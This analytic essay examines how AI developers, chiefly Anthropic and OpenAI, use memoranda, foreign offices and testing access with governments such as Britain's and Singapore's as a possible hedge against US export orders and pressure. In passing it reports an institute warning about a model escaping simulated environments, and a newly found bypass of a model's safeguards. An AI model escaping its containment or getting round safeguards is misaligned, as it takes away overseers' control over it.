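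Open-weight models are easier still for foreigners to test. An opinion article in Just Security cites NIST's analysis of Kimi K3 as evidence that such reviews are feasible, though it says China would probably not want to submit its models to an American agency. American companies generally disclose more test results than Chinese ones. Another Just Security article overstates this difference when it complains that American developers publish extensive test results while Chinese ones do not, since DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in 2025. As a result of the difference, Americans learn about Chinese models mainly by running them, and the Chinese rely mainly on what is published about the best American models.

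AISI can measure the gap between American and Chinese models by downloading the latest Chinese model, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best ones. The draft exempts technology that is already public, but a company with a much more dangerous model might keep the weights to itself, or the Chinese government might tell it to. The United States would then have to bargain for information about Chinese AI, and it would have little to offer in return if it had refused to tell China anything about its own.

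## Why developers cultivate foreign governments

Outside the European Union, foreign governments see unreleased American models only because the companies agree to it. The same companies sign memoranda with those governments, open offices in their capitals and sell to their ministries. A developer on bad terms with its own government, as Anthropic has been since its dispute with the Pentagon, might hope that friendly foreign governments would protect it, and so have its own reason to keep them informed.

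### The ties and what each provides

On 13 February 2025 Dario Amodei and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum on using Anthropic's AI in public services. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which is "voluntary, not legally binding", Anthropic would also continue its research with AISI on security risks. Kyle's former department later hired the company to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website. Anthropic said the assistant would start by helping people find jobs and training.

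OpenAI (2025) announced its own memorandum with Britain that July to speed up the country's adoption of AI. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched two months earlier, offers to help foreign governments build data centres, but in coordination with the US government, so it gives the company little protection against that government.

Anthropic signed a memorandum with Australia in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026) and another with Singapore in October. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore agreement provides for technical exchanges on testing and incident response. More than 1,500 engineers at Singapore's government technology agency already use Anthropic's coding tool.

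| Tie | Commercial use | Possible protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Contacts and a route to sales | A minister who may lobby for the developer | Nobody has to honour it |
| Office and staff | Talent and customers | People abroad who know the models | The host can bar foreign staff from the models |
| Data centre | Capacity near customers | A copy of the model outside the host state | The host controls exports of chips and can restrict weights |
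| Public-sector contract | Revenue | A government that would suffer from a cut-off | The host may not care |
| Early access for testers | Advice on flaws, and credibility | Experts who can confirm the developer's claims | The host can ask the developer to stop |

### Commercial and protective motives

The companies say their reasons are growth and better public services. The protective motive is an inference, mostly from timing. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March 2026. In April the company, which then had just over 200 people in London, announced an office there with room for 800.

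In *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026), Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House said the dispute might have sped up the expansion and wondered whether the move was "political signalling" to the Trump administration. But she also pointed to Britain's low corporate taxes and the cluster of AI companies around King's Cross, and said it could well have happened within a few years anyway.

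OpenAI's behaviour supports the commercial explanation. It had no similar quarrel with Washington, yet in the same week it signalled that it would more than double its British workforce. In May it put S$300 million (about $235 million) into a laboratory in Singapore. Days before the British announcement, it had pulled out of a large data centre project in north-east England because of energy costs and worries about copyright law. If OpenAI had wanted the data centre as insurance against its own government, it might have accepted the high energy costs.

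The timing also fails to explain Anthropic's first British memorandum, which came a year before its break with the Pentagon.

Anthropic does worry about its own government. In its prospectus, it warns investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is good evidence that the company sees the danger, but not that it considers foreign ties a remedy. A single office can also serve both purposes, so outsiders may be unable to determine the motive.

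### Witnesses and diplomats

A host government might accuse a developer of selling a dangerous model and order it to stop. If the evidence is secret, customers have only the company's word against the government's. A foreign institute that has tested the model can give a third opinion. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic mentioned in its public statement that AISI had helped test the model's safeguards. AISI could have judged independently whether the newly found bypass was serious, though publishing that judgement would have meant taking sides against Washington.

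Foreign employees could also be witnesses. The host state can cut off a British researcher's access to a model overnight, but she would still remember what the model did. Her employment contract and perhaps American export law would still bind her, so she could lose her job or face prosecution for talking. She would also know more about what the company built than about how an American agency used it.

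Diplomatic support was ineffective at first. After the June order, Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House to restore British access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. British lobbying had more success in October, when the White House withdrew its request to keep new models from AISI.

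Both times, Britain was seeking access for itself. Its interests happened to match Anthropic's because the company wanted to sell its models abroad. They would match less well if the American government punished a developer without cutting off foreigners. After the Pentagon's designation in March, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote a letter accusing the administration of trying to "intimidate and punish" the company, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The letter had no visible effect on the designation, which an American judge later set aside under one of the two laws the Pentagon had used.

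American demand for Anthropic's models also seems to have helped the company more than foreign sympathy did. In April Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the meeting to the administration's interest in Mythos, and quotes a source close to the talks saying that going without the model "would be a gift to China". In February, by contrast, the Pentagon had been able to turn to OpenAI within hours. A developer's bargaining power therefore depends a good deal on whether a rival can replace it.

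### The threat to move abroad

Several foreign politicians have offered Anthropic a new base. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to invite it to grow in the city, which he said could provide a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, citing the Financial Times, reports that officials in Britain's technology department then worked on proposals for a larger office and a dual stock listing. A dual listing would let investors trade Anthropic's shares in London as well as New York, but the company would still be American.

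Austria went further in June, while Fable 5 was offline. Its digital affairs secretary, Alexander Proell, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner proposing the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offering legal certainty, market access and capital. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that he did not explain how this could happen and accepted that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment. In *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, the Norwegian journalist Knudsen (2026) also questioned how realistic the idea was.

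Anthropic is an American company, and changing its registered address would not release it from American law. If its existing shareholders kept at least 80% of a new foreign parent company, American tax law would generally treat the parent as American. If it merged with a European company instead, the US government could review the deal on national security grounds and block it.

The weights would be easy to copy but hard to move abroad legally, because the Commerce Department could require an export licence. It would have a stronger legal basis for doing so than it had in June. Copies may already be in foreign data centres, since developers often run their models close to their customers. But if Amazon or Google owns the data centre, the American government can order the company to switch the model off. An allied government could seize the machines, though it would risk a far larger dispute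 than the one it was trying to help with.

The staff could leave without the weights and start again. Americans among them would still have to obey American export law, and might need a licence to share what they know about training methods. The group would also have to pay for a new training run, which Abecassis and colleagues estimate would cost over $1 billion, and would probably need American chips.

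A host state may still claim authority over a company that has moved abroad. In one small example, the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal under China's export rules.

A threat to leave also has to make financial sense. If a developer would lose 60% of its sales by moving but only 10% to the host's sanctions by staying, no official would believe the threat. The developer could more plausibly threaten to put its next office or data centre abroad. The host would then lose some jobs and tax revenue but keep all its control over the existing models.

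Foreign customers may give the host a stronger reason for restraint. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warns that export controls lead countries and companies to look for alternatives. A foreign government with a large contract can threaten to switch suppliers without any help from the developer, and an American company that pays American taxes would bear the loss.

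### What Anthropic did in June and September

Anthropic had to choose between its own government and its foreign partners twice in 2026. When it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it had memoranda with Britain and Australia, but neither protected those governments. DW reports that the company complied but disputed that the findings justified a recall, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

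The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If Commerce issued a similar order once the London office was full, hundreds of people might have to stop working on the company's best models. Such an order would let the host harm a developer through the same foreign staff who are supposed to make the developer less dependent on it.

To get its models back, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access, staff and computing power. It sought protection by making concessions to the government that threatened it, rather than by cultivating foreign governments as a hedge.

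In September AISI lost its early access to new models, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed memoranda with Britain that mentioned work with AISI. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the institute's earlier access "patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government.

These episodes are weak evidence about a more extreme case. In June Anthropic faced a formal order with criminal penalties, and it had good reason to expect a settlement. A company whose leaders thought a president was using their model to seize power might take far greater legal risks. But it would have less time to organise, and the government would watch it more closely.

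### Company diplomacy and its critics

Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an elected official. If either used foreign ministers to resist the American government, a private company would be conducting its own foreign policy. Foreign ties that protect a developer from an abusive president would also protect it from a sensible safety law. Altman showed how this might work in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

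A defender of the companies could reply that telling an ally's experts what a model can do is much less presumptuous than bargaining over where to move. The British and Australian memoranda are public, and elected governments signed them. This is a fair defence of sharing information, but not of private promises to a foreign minister or a plan to hide the weights. Congress could reduce the doubt by specifying what a developer may share with allies. Rosen (2026), of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, treats the Pentagon dispute as a failure of governance. Clearer rules would leave companies and officials with fewer of these questions to dispute.

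Some company diplomacy might also be illegal. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority to defeat American measures. An agreement to improve a government website is safe, but asking Britain to lobby against an export order comes closer to violating the act. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked for Starmer's help in June. Prosecutors have brought only two cases under the act, both before the Civil War, and won neither. Export law is the more practical danger, because a developer could break it just by showing controlled technical information to a foreign tester.

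Even legal foreign ties may provoke the host government. Constantin cites reporting that OpenAI and Google sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Chinese companies on a Pentagon list. The sales were apparently lawful, but an official who already distrusted a developer might see its Asian offices as a source of leaks. Anthropic's prospectus warns that American government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer can reduce this risk by building its foreign ties before any dispute arises and telling Washington about them. Starting during a dispute without looking disloyal would be much harder.

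Foreign governments may also go easy on a company they buy from or hope to attract. Britain signed its first memorandum with Anthropic in the same week it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that the institute would put less emphasis on privacy, which a government would violate if it used AI to search its citizens' messages. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

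The coincidence does not show that Anthropic influenced the change, and AISI has since published much that the company would have preferred to keep quiet. AISI's December warning, for example, included Mythos 5.2's escapes from simulated environments. Pressure from Washington may be a bigger problem than contracts. Days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

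Still, the British arrangement leaves a conflict of interest. AISI belongs to the technology department, which also chose Anthropic for GOV.UK and drew up the plans to bring more of the company to London. A frank report on Anthropic's models could endanger that investment if the findings were unfavorable. Britain could make AISI independent of the department and guarantee its right to publish. The companies might resist that guarantee, since Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators publish, according to a Reuters report that Constantin cites.
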